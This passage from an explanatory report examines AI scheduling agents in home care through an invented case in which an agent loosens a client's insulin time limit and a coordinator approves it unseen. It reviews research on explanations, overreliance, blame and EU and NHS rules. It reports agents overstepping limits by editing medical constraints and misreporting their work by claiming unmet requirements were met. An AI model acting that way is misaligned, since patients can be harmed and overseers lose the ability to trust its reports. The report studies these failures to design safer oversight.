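| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% |

People found the one-sided argument helpful most often, but they also accepted the most wrong answers with it. An agency that chose explanations by asking staff which they liked would have picked the worst of the five for catching errors. The differences are small, though. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and people accepted about four more of them with the one-sided argument than with no explanation. According to the paper's summary, reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but in this table it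 raised acceptance only of the correct ones.

A larger experiment had a similar result. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and three-quarters also saw a written explanation. People followed the AI more often when its prediction came with a neutrally worded explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate. An unplanned follow-up analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

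In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how people review an agent's trace. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that searches the web. One task in the first study was to compare annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price that it could not find, much as the agent in Mr Hale's case filled in a time limit. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

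The second study compared ways of summarising a finished run. People recognised 39% of the wrong results when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. However, the tasks differed and some may have been easier. People who missed an error often wrote that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart of Mr Hale's morning would also look reasonable, because it would show that the agent read Ana's message, prepared the visits, called the optimiser and proposed a rota.

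In the third study, the researchers linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence in the trace. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. Participants judged 77% of results correctly instead of 73%, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. When they wrongly accepted a result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace. Green ticks may have contributed to this, because the screen took them from the agent's own account and so showed a tick even for requirements the agent had wrongly reported as met.

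The five main studies measured different things, and none tested whether staff could find the cause of a harmful schedule afterwards.

| Study | Liking | Trust or reliance | Spotting an error | Finding the cause after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Callahan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, students knew the roster had failed | Partly, they looked for clashing rules |
| Shia and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
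| Palod and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marusich and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Yes | Confidence only | Yes | No |

The closest evidence on causes comes from programming. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback but could see only its output. The agent never completed a full task, because many faults in the code could produce the same visible result. A late visit can likewise result from a wrong limit, a sick carer or a traffic jam.

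### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

Defenders of explanations reply that these experiments often used the wrong sort. They argue that an explanation helps when it makes checking an answer easier than working it out again. Otherwise, people will skip the check and either trust the system or ignore it. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) by having people solve mazes with an AI's advice. Explanations led people to follow wrong advice less often on hard mazes, where an explanation saved a lot of effort, but made little difference on easy ones.

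Results from logic questions fit this argument. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people corrected 47.5% of an AI's wrong answers when they had its explanations, compared with 27.5% when they had only its answers. Even with explanations, they left more than half the errors uncorrected. People can check an explanation of a logic answer against the question itself, whereas Palod's participants had little to check a physics argument against. The employees who repaired schedules with the tool from Leigh and colleagues may also have benefited from easier checking.

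How long the coordinator needs to check the visits depends on where the care plan is. Suppose she needs two minutes to open a client's plan and find the time limit. Checking all 14 visits would take 28 minutes, but Ben is due to start work. If each limit appeared beside the relevant line of the plan, she might need ten seconds per visit, or less than two and a half minutes for all 14. If the software highlighted the one medical limit that had become looser, she could check it almost at once.

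### Four people and one record

Other people besides the coordinator need explanations, and a screen designed for her would suit few of them. *Beyond the black box in healthcare operations* (Brobbey, Bhosale and Ackom, 2026) reviewed 187 studies of explainable AI in health care. Only nine concerned operations, such as staffing and patient flow, and only three of those even partly adapted explanations to the user's job.

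Brobbey and colleagues propose a governance framework that distinguishes roles by the information each one needs. They built it from published research and have not tested it in a hospital. A charge nurse, who runs a ward during a shift, needs to know about current bottlenecks, what to do now and when to call for help. A nurse manager needs to know how work is shared out and what other staffing options exist. Quality officers need trends, audit trails and a record of how often staff override the system, while a governance committee also needs software versions and the origin of the data.

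*ExpliCareNEXT*, by Hermann, van Ledden and colleagues, describes a German project that is designing an AI system for elderly care. One set of functions would help supervisors set priorities, and another would advise carers on what to do. In early interviews and workshops, carers wanted explanations that fitted the situation in front of them, and a way to check and override the advice. Scores showing how much each factor had influenced a recommendation were not enough.

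Language was a bigger obstacle than the researchers had expected. Many care homes rely on staff from abroad, and a carer who struggles with the system's language may follow its advice blindly or reject all of it. The project had not yet evaluated its system, so these are first impressions, but they are a good reason not to send Ben the coordinator's screen.

The four views might look like this for Mr Hale's morning. The allocation is inferred from the two papers, neither of which covers outside investigators.

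| Person | Question | What to show | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator, before approval | Is any of this unsafe? | Loosened limits, the care plan and workable alternatives | Routine technical steps |
| Ben, before he sets off | Where do I go, and what can't wait? | "Insulin, start by 08:30", in a language he reads well, and a button to report a problem | Ana's illness and other carers' records |
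| Manager, each month | Does this keep happening? | Number of medical limits loosened, and how many changes staff rejected | Individual approval times |
| Outside investigator | What happened, and who knew what? | The full trace, software versions and an exact copy of each screen | Only personal details irrelevant to the case |

The view on Ben's phone could have prevented the late visit on its own. If it had shown the care plan's limit beside his planned arrival at 10:30, he could have called the office before driving to Mr Lund. This only works if the limit on his phone comes from the care plan, not the rota.

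All four views should draw on the same log entries, and ordinary code, not a language model, should copy the times and names into each view.

Privacy limits how much a schedule display can explain. The Taiwanese hospital showed nurses only their own data, which protected their colleagues' privacy but meant the display couldn't fully answer "why me and not her?" A manager who can see both records may have to answer that question in person.

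### A safer approval screen

The original screen listed 14 new visit times and a single button. A better one would put Mr Hale's visit at the top, apart from the 13 routine changes, with an entry like this:

| Part of the screen | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Latest start moved from 08:30 to 11:00 |
| Care plan, version 7 | "Insulin. Visit to start by 08:30." |
| Planned visit | 10:30, two hours after the care plan's limit |
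| Agent's stated source, not verified | Rota guide, version 3 |
| If the limit stays at 08:30 | Ben sees Mr Hale at 08:30. Mr Lund's visit starts 45 minutes late and Mrs Nour's an hour late |
| Choices | Restore 08:30 and make a new rota, or ask a nurse to authorise 11:00 |

The software can fill in the fifth row by rerunning the optimiser with the original limit. The coordinator then sees the cost of both options and can reject the change without building a new rota herself. The 13 routine changes can share one approval button, but each should show its old and new values and link to its source.

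Ordinary code, rather than the agent, should decide which changes are high-risk by comparing each new limit with the care plan, because an agent that has misread a medical limit as a preference would probably classify the change as routine. The code depends on someone having marked the limit as medical, so a change to a visit with no such marking should not automatically go into the routine list.

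The quotation from the care plan should appear on the screen itself rather than behind a link. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that links to sources have helped reduce over-reliance in some earlier studies, although few people opened them. A coordinator with 14 changes to approve is unlikely to open them more often.

The evidence for the individual features is uneven:

| Feature | Status | Basis |
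|---|---|---|
| Old and new limits side by side | Mostly inference | Users in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked to see more clearly how a plan had changed |
| Care plan quoted beside the change | Inference | The argument about cheaper checking, with support from mazes and logic questions |
| High-risk changes kept separate | Inference | None of these studies tested it |
| Link from each change to its source | Mixed evidence | Linked evidence came with faster error finding, but also with more confidence in wrong judgements |
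| Consequences of keeping the old limit | Indirect evidence | People accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides |
| A way to override the agent | Carers' request | Early interviews and workshops in Germany |

For the riskiest changes, the screen could also ask the coordinator to enter the limit from the care plan before showing the agent's 11:00. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers some support for this. People who saw an AI's suggested answers improved significantly only on questions the AI had got right. People who worked on parts of a question without seeing those answers showed no such pattern, but they weren't clearly better at the questions the AI had got wrong. Typing in a time is also tedious, and if staff had to do it ten times a morning, they would soon copy whatever they saw.

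An agency can test the new screen before relying on it. In a copy of the system, it could have coordinators review proposed schedule changes for several realistic mornings, some with a loosened medical limit and some without, with half the coordinators using the old screen. It should count both the bad changes they approve and the good ones they reject, since a screen that led people to reject everything would also stop every bad change. Afterwards, it could tell each coordinator that Mr Hale's visit was late, hand over the record and measure how long they take to find the 06:13 entry.

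## How should responsibility be divided between software makers, employers and staff?

On the original approval screen, the coordinator had almost no chance of noticing that Mr Hale's limit had changed. But she clicked the button, so managers and relatives will probably hold her responsible first. Whether that is fair depends partly on what they mean by "responsible".

### Four meanings of "responsible"

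The agent caused the late visit, in the sense that Ben would have reached Mr Hale by 08:30 if it had kept to the limit in the care plan. Ana's illness was also a cause, but nobody would blame her for it. A person is to blame only if they did something wrong, knowingly or carelessly, without a good excuse.

People who did nothing wrong can still have a duty to explain a failure and put things right. The agency's manager may have been asleep at 06:13 but still owes the Hale family an account of what happened. Putting things right here means getting Mr Hale medical help, checking whether the agent has loosened other clients' limits, and making sure the failure can't happen again.

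Software can cause harm, but it can't be to blame or owe anybody anything. An agent can write an apology and move a visit back to 08:30, but it loses nothing if the apology is false, it has no money to compensate anyone, and the vendor may replace its language model next week. Luna, the shop agent in San Francisco, wrote that if the shop failed, the failure would be its own, but the owners bore the shop's losses.

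### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can fairly be blamed for what it does. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine learns from the manual how it will behave, and accepts responsibility by using it. If the machine behaves differently, the maker is responsible. But a machine that learns changes its own rules while it works, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do.

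One of Matthias's examples is a system that schedules the lifts in an office tower and learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. Matthias argues that the maker could not have predicted or prevented this.

But a maker can often prevent a failure without predicting it. A few lines of ordinary code could override a lift's learning program and send a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. The vendor of Mr Hale's rota software could likewise have prevented the 06:13 entry without foreseeing it, by blocking any change to a medical limit unless a nurse had authorised the change.

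Statistics help a good deal in deciding who is responsible for a scheduling error. Matthias thinks they are no help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't rule out an error. But suppose a vendor's tests show that its agent gets one medical limit in 50 wrong. A manager who has seen that figure knows there will be more errors, even though nobody can say which client will be affected next. If the manager still lets the agent edit limits unchecked, they are knowingly risking other people's health.

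His argument fits today's agents only loosely. The language model in a rota agent usually doesn't keep learning while in use, and a vendor can often keep using one version for a while. The model's behaviour is still hard to predict because nobody wrote it down as rules, but the vendor can test that version before release.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the gap in blame. A second opens when people can't explain their own part in a decision, and a third when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. The fourth opens when those who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to prevent it. The paper also notes that such gaps are older than AI. Large organisations have long spread decisions over so many people that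 no one person seems to be at fault, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

All four gaps could occur in Mr Hale's case. The agent may have made an error that nobody could have foreseen. The coordinator can't explain the 11:00 limit. If the local council pays for his care, its officials may not be able to explain it either, because a private company holds the records. And the vendor's engineers may have assumed that protecting medical limits was the agency's job, while the agency assumed the software did it. The last gap probably matters most, because it arises before anyone is harmed and is the easiest to close.

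Critics say there is no responsibility gap, because somebody always chose to use the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci partly agree. They think a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be to blame when it kills civilians, even though nobody could have predicted that particular failure. At Mr Hale's agency, someone signed the contract and the operations manager gave the agent permission to edit visits.

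The reply works well for the duties to explain and to put things right, which an organisation can take on simply by choosing to use a system, but less well for blame. An agency might test an agent thoroughly, restrict what it can change, and still see it fail through bad luck. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accepted this in a 2016 paper that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss at length. Bridges sometimes collapse through nobody's fault, and Simpson and Müller think society can tolerate similar failures of intelligent machines if makers keep the risk as low as technically feasible and no individual bears an unfair share of it.

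Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves engineers to decide what counts as safe enough. The objection has some force in home care. A vendor might honestly believe that one wrong limit in 50 is the best its agent can do, but Mr Hale's nurse would hardly accept that, and keeping medical limits out of the agent's reach is an easy alternative. It may be tolerable that occasionally nobody is to blame for a failure. There is much less excuse for having nobody responsible for explaining it or putting it right, since the organisations can settle both in advance.

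### Why blame falls on the nearest person

Even where several people share responsibility, blame may settle on one of them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator instead protects the reputation of the technology, by taking the blame even though they may have had little control over it.

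One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". It later emerged that managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a filter and had told staff to cut corners when testing valves.

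Like that control room, the coordinator's screen left out the one measurement she needed. Elish says plainly that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the newspapers largely blamed them and looked no further. However, she chose famous accidents to illustrate an idea, so we can't tell from her article how often operators get more than their share of the blame.

The later outcome of another of her cases partly supports her argument. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Accident investigators had found that the driver was looking at her phone, so she was at fault, though she may also have carried blame that belonged partly to others.

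In medicine, the same worry is called the "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws unwanted heat away from a machine. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor who can either accept an AI system's recommendation or ignore it and decide alone. The doctor may not know how the system reached its advice or for which patients it is less accurate, but is still answerable for the decision. A patient who sues will usually find it easier to prove a doctor's mistake than a defect in the software. Lawton and colleagues would prefer systems that show the likely effects of each option without recommending one.

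Doctors' organisations have taken up the argument. The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes a GP who follows an AI system's advice to raise a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The patient then has a serious bleed. The society wants the developer to share the liability. That seems reasonable, but the society represents doctors and both of its cases are hypothetical. It acknowledges that the number of such claims may not be clear for years. Lawton's article is also an opinion piece, and he lists himself under competing interests as "a potential liability sink".

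The GP was also better placed to spot a mistake than Mr Hale's coordinator. A GP can look at the blood tests and knows what a safe dose is, while the coordinator had a list of times and nothing to compare them with. The coordinator is less likely than a doctor to face a claim for damages, because her employer would normally pay, but she could more easily lose her job.

### How people assign blame in experiments

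In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame for invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A person and a machine shared control of the car, one driving and the other able to step in. When only one made a mistake, people put more blame on that one, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human.

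In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested something closer to an approval step. They asked 1,334 American adults to imagine they were jurors in a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. Different groups read different accounts of what an AI system had found. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

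| What the AI system found | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system involved | 56% | 65% |
| It missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| It found the problem and the radiologist still missed it | 73% | 79% |

When the radiologist and the software both missed the problem, the mock jurors blamed the radiologist only slightly less than one who had worked alone, and the differences could be due to chance. They were much harsher when the software had caught the problem and the radiologist had missed it. The jurors judged only the radiologist, so the experiment can't show how much they would have blamed the software's maker.

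A care agency should expect the same from a better approval screen. If the software highlights a loosened insulin limit and the coordinator approves it anyway, people will blame her more than they would have with the old screen, and the added blame will be more justified.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha, 2021) describes two experiments, each with 200 people, on eight kinds of responsibility for decisions about whether to release defendants on bail. Participants blamed an AI system about as much as a person who did the same task, and expected both to justify their decisions. They gave the human more of the continuing duties, such as those that come with a job. Blaming the agent may be a natural reaction for Mr Hale's family too, but it won't get them an explanation they can rely on or make tomorrow's visit safer.

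All of these people were strangers reading short invented stories, none of which was about a rota. Relatives and employers who know the coordinator may judge her differently.

### What nurses say about responsibility for schedules

The Swiss focus groups in *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* suggest why nurses want people to stay responsible for the rota. The nurses doubted that software could tell how tired or upset a colleague was. "A computer can't feel how someone's really doing," one home-care nurse said. The nurses also pointed out that the result depends on the data, and that someone has to step in when the system breaks down.

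But some people in the groups also looked forward to sharing the burden. A hospital nurse thought it would help "when decisions don't feel personal anymore", because it would take pressure off the people who make the hard decisions. That relief is hard to reconcile with the groups' wish for managers to keep responsibility. A manager who tells a nurse that the computer gave her the Christmas shift avoids an argument by giving up some of that responsibility.

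The four groups had 22 participants in all, including six in the group for managers and planners. None had used an AI scheduler. The researchers took notes during the discussions but did not fully transcribe the recordings, and they acknowledge that confident speakers may have dominated. The groups talked about fairness, work-life balance and what they wanted from AI. The planned topics did not include who should answer when a bad schedule harms a patient. When participants said that responsibility should stay with people, they may have meant that people should make the final decision, not that they were offering to take the blame.

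In *Value Co-Creation Between Nurses and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 19 nurses and eight nurse managers in China who already used AI at least three times a week for work such as handover notes and teaching materials. These participants too wanted nurses to make the final decisions, and one manager described nurses' clinical judgment as the safeguard. But one nurse found it exhausting to keep checking and correcting the output, and a manager compared AI to "adding another whip", because the faster nurses worked, the more they had to do.

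Rota software could easily have the same effect. If an agent saves a coordinator an hour a day and her employer gives her 20 more clients, she loses the time she needed for checking. Still, interviews can only show what staff want and fear, not whether nurses catch the mistakes. These participants were also frequent users, who may like AI more than their colleagues do.

### When does human approval count?

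Many organisations respond to worries about AI by promising that a person will approve every decision. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require, and that promising it makes faulty software easier to introduce.

Skill alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced radiologists got 80% of the scans right when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced also fell, from 82% to 46%. These specialists could examine the scans themselves, while Mr Hale's coordinator had no comparable evidence to check.

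Matthias rightly argued that nobody would need a machine if an expert had to check everything it did. But software can pick out the few changes that could hurt someone. Of the 14 changes at 06:20, only one loosened a medical limit.

An approver can fairly answer for a decision only if she has enough time, the right information, the necessary skill and the authority to refuse. The coordinator had too little of most of these. The case, including the details about her training, is invented.

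| Condition | What it means in practice | The coordinator at 06:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | She can check the risky changes before they take effect | 14 changes to check, about 28 minutes' work, with carers soon to set off |
| Information | She sees the old value, the new value and the source | New visit times only |
| Skill | She knows which changes are dangerous and how the agent tends to go wrong | She knows insulin is urgent, but nobody has told her that the agent can edit limits |
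| Authority to refuse | She can reject one change without penalty and has a workable alternative | One button for all 14, and if she refuses she must build the rota by hand |

She needs all four at once. Another hour would not have helped her, because the limits weren't on the screen. Formal control is not enough either. Lawton and colleagues give the example of Tesla crashes in which the automatic driving system switched itself off less than a second before impact, leaving the driver in charge with no time to act.

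Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a similar test for a whole system. For everything important the system does, at least one person involved in designing or using it should understand what it can and can't do, know that they may have to answer for it, and be able to fulfil that responsibility. This need not be the person who clicks the button. At Mr Hale's agency, it might be the operations manager, who gave the agent permission to edit visits and had weeks to think about it. If the agency can't name such a person, it should not have switched the agent on.

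However, a coordinator can't escape responsibility by staying ignorant. She would also be partly at fault if she had noticed months earlier that the screen never showed limits and had kept clicking without telling anyone. If she reported it and her manager told her to carry on, most of that fault would be the manager's. She would be wise to make the report in writing.

### England's standards for makers and users

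England already requires both the makers of health software and the organisations that use it to assess the risks to patients. Two national standards set out these duties. They date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products, including social care providers.

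The manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer, who reviews the risks and signs off the product. The officer must currently be a registered health or care professional. The manufacturer also keeps a hazard log, which lists each way the product could harm someone, what the manufacturer has done about it and what risk remains. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, the documents must be good enough for the organisation using the product to make its own informed assessment. The organisation needs its own assessment because some of the risk comes from how it sets up the software and trains its staff.

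For the fault in Mr Hale's case, the two logs might contain these invented entries:

| | Vendor's log (DCB0129) | Agency's log (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent replaces a medical time limit with a default | A client gets insulin late because of a changed limit |
| Prevention | Code blocks the change unless a nurse authorises it | Staff mark every medical limit in the care plans |
| Check | Test 500 altered care plans before each release | Compare rota limits with care plans every morning |
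| Remaining risk | The block fails if nobody has marked the limit as medical | New clients may have unmarked limits for a day or two |
| Review again when | The language model, instructions or form change | The vendor sends an update or staff report a near miss |

The agency can see from the vendor's "remaining risk" that it has to mark the limits. Neither company could then say it thought this was the other's job.

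It is less clear whether the standards cover a rota agent. The 2018 versions define health IT broadly, as products that provide electronic information for health or social care. A visit list with the entry "insulin, start by 08:30" seems to fit. Software that only allocates nurses' weekend shifts is a more doubtful case, though an unfilled shift can also harm patients. NHS England's consultation gives patient records and systems that support clinical decisions as examples, but not rotas. However, DCB0129 is listed in the adult social care section of the standards directory, under the title *Clinical Risk Management*. A home-care agency would be sensible to ask for the vendor's hazard log whether or not the law entitles it to one.

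Official sources also differ on how binding the standards are. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is legally required. According to the review, health and care bodies must for now only "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. The review adds that future versions will probably use newer powers to bind both these bodies and IT suppliers.

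The standards were already due for an update. All 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 found important gaps in them, including in the governance of AI and the way complex systems interact. The groups also thought that compliance checks were too weak. In a public consultation that closed on 11 September 2026, NHS England asked whether its guidance should extend to AI, and whether the standards should cover connections to other companies' systems and an organisation's accountability for risks that pass from one system to another.

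The question about connected systems matters a great deal for agents. The vendor in Mr Hale's case built the rota software but probably rents the language model from another company. If that company changes the model, the agent may behave differently even though the vendor hasn't changed its own code. The vendor should therefore treat a new model as a new release and retest the agent. Many small home-care agencies also have no registered nurse with time to act as safety officer. The consultation asked how to support small organisations, but a group of agencies could already share a safety officer.

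### Who should answer for Mr Hale's visit?

The division below assumes that the 11:00 limit came from a default in the vendor's form, as the repeat runs suggested. It also assumes that the agency had not restricted the agent's permission and that nobody knew of the fault beforehand.

| | To blame? | Must explain | Must put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Probably not, unless it hid a known defect or changed the model without notice | Which model version ran, and its known weaknesses | Any defect in the model itself |
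| Scheduling vendor | Yes, for letting a default replace a medical limit and for a screen that hid the change | How the limit changed, and which other agencies use the same form | The form, the screen and the missing block, for every customer |
| Care agency | Yes, for letting the agent edit visits without protecting medical limits | The whole event, to Mr Hale and his family | His care, other clients' limits and the agent's permissions |
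| Coordinator | No, or very little | What she saw and did at 06:20 | Report the problem and help correct the rota |
| Ben, the carer | No | When he arrived and what he found | Get help for Mr Hale at once |

The table has no row for the scheduling agent because the vendor or the agency has to provide anything the agency might want from it, such as a log or a corrected rota. This is true even though the agent contributed more than anyone to the late visit.

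The coordinator's row shows that a person can help cause a failure without being to blame for it. Shah's method for dividing a failure between two mistakes would assign a sizeable share to the approval, because a proper check would have saved the visit. That is useful when redesigning the screen, but it doesn't justify disciplining someone who could not have made the check.

The agency itself should explain the failure to Mr Hale's family, even where the vendor is more to blame. Mr Hale is the agency's client and has probably never heard of the vendor. If the agency sends his family to the vendor, and the vendor refers them to the model supplier, they could easily spend months without an answer. The agency can argue over blame with its suppliers separately.

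Now suppose the vendor had warned the agency two weeks earlier that the agent sometimes replaced medical limits with defaults, and had advised switching off automatic edits until the vendor fixed the fault. If the operations manager read the warning and did nothing, most of the blame shifts to the agency. This is close to Matthias's point about manuals, since the agency knew what the software might do and had a way to prevent it.

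A warning doesn't always shift blame this far. If the vendor put it on page nine of the release notes, or gave the agency no way to switch off the edits, it mainly protected itself. If the vendor could have blocked the edits remotely that afternoon, it should have done so. And if the manager merely forwarded the warning to the coordinator with "please check limits", he gave her a duty she couldn't carry out, because the limits still weren't on her screen.

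Suppose instead that there was no warning, but the coordinator had seen the old limit. If she approved the change despite having the safer screen and a few minutes to check, she is clearly to blame, along with whoever let the agent make the change. If "08:30 → 11:00" was the ninth row of a crowded table and the phone was ringing, she made the kind of slip that a good screen should prevent, and her share of the blame is small.

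The vendor is hardly less to blame in either version. Blame isn't a fixed amount that people divide between them, so a vendor that sets a dangerous default isn't excused by someone else's careless approval.

Ben's responsibility could change too. If his phone had shown the care plan's limit, he should have rung the office. If he rang and nobody answered, the agency would have to explain why a carer with an urgent question at 08:20 couldn't reach anyone.

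## What does the law require to be logged, explained and compensated?

Mr Hale's family may want to see the log, get an explanation or claim compensation, and each of these depends on a different law. Most are general laws on data protection, product safety or work, and few mention rotas. Several change around December 2026, so it matters when the failure happened and when the vendor put the software on the market.

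| Rule | Where | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | EU | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | EU | In force since 2018; the EU Court clarified the right to an explanation in 2025 |
| Platform Work Directive | EU | Countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law |
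| New Product Liability Directive | EU | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| HIPAA security rule | US | In force |
| AB 316 | California | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New rules on automated decisions | UK | In force since 5 February 2026 |

EU law would not normally govern a home-care agency in England, so for the EU rules we assume that Mr Hale, his agency and its software vendor are all in Ireland.

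### Which schedulers are high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Software that is not part of a regulated product is high-risk if its intended use appears on a list called Annex III. Three entries matter for scheduling in care:

- Point 4(b) covers systems that allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, monitor or evaluate workers, or make decisions about the terms of their work.
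- Point 5(a) covers systems that decide who gets essential public services, when a public authority or someone acting for it uses them.
- Point 5(d), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, covers the dispatch of emergency services and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and its online examples suggest these answers for four common kinds of scheduler:

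| What the scheduler does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Allocates shifts by punctuality, declined offers or ratings | Yes | It judges workers' behaviour |
| Routes visits by travel time, availability and qualifications | Usually not | These are neutral facts about the job |
| Books ordinary medical appointments | Usually not | It doesn't deal with life-threatening emergencies |
| Decides the order of patients in an emergency department | Yes | It is a triage system |

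The European Commission's *Employment* page gives an example of the first kind, from retail and logistics. The scheduler ranks workers for each slot and gives the most important shifts to the best performers, so lower-ranked workers may get fewer shifts and less pay. A care agency that used its rota software to reward reliable carers would be doing much the same.

An agency can easily move from the second kind to the first. If the software schedules around Ana's sick leave this morning, it is using her availability, but if it counts how often she has been ill this year and offers her fewer visits, it is evaluating her behaviour, and perhaps her health. The Taiwanese hospital's estimate of each nurse's workload is harder to classify, because the draft guidelines list "inferred productivity traits" among the data that make a system high-risk.

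The law firm Faegre Drinker reads the draft as presuming that shift-scheduling algorithms are high-risk. That seems too broad, because the draft expressly excludes task allocation that relies only on neutral criteria. However, a scheduler that uses only such criteria might still be high-risk if it changes the terms of someone's work. The draft also excludes everyday decisions such as lunch breaks, but many home carers are paid by the visit, so a rota that regularly halves someone's visits also halves their income.

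The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes AI as high-risk if it shares out limited home-care hours among eligible people, and names local authorities as likely users. Mr Hale's agent rearranges existing visits, but on a morning with too few carers it decides who goes without, and the local authority may be paying the agency to make that choice. The draft guidelines extend the public-authority entries to private companies that do outsourced work, but they do not settle whether rearranging one morning's visits counts as allocating a service.

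The example about medical appointments addresses only point 5(d), so a booking agent that decided who qualified for a publicly funded service could still fall under 5(a). The Commission classes a system as high-risk if it picks out life-threatening calls waiting in an emergency queue, even when a person then decides what to do. A GP practice's phone agent that books appointments and passes urgent callers to staff falls between the two examples. Software that makes a clinical assessment is usually a medical device, which the Act covers by a separate route.

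Some older schedulers fall outside the Act's definition of AI, which excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as the Belgian hospital's spreadsheet macro. The European Commission's 2025 guidance on the definition also excludes some established optimisation methods, so an optimiser on its own may be exempt. A language-model agent clearly meets the definition. The Commission would assess linked components as one system, so a vendor that adds an agent to an exempt optimiser could bring the whole product under the Act.

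Whether a system is classed as high-risk depends on what it is for, so a vendor can't avoid that class by adding an approval button. The vendor can claim an exemption if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. The Commission's example is a tool that arranges job interviews around people's calendars.

All these lines come from draft guidelines. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the guidelines will not be binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that national regulators are expected to follow them. According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

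### What must a high-risk scheduler record and explain?

If the rota software in Mr Hale's case also ranked carers by reliability, it would be high-risk, and the vendor and the agency would each have duties under the Act.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, throughout its life. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It doesn't mention the old value of a changed limit or the source a rota agent read. A regulator could argue that a log without this information can't reveal risks, but a vendor could reply that the Act doesn't require those fields.

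Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer each to keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. L&E Global's *EU*, a guide for employers, explains the deployer's duty. The period has to suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, may change it. Six months would have been too short in Columbus, where inspectors were still interviewing managers in February 2023, about nine months after the missed appointment.

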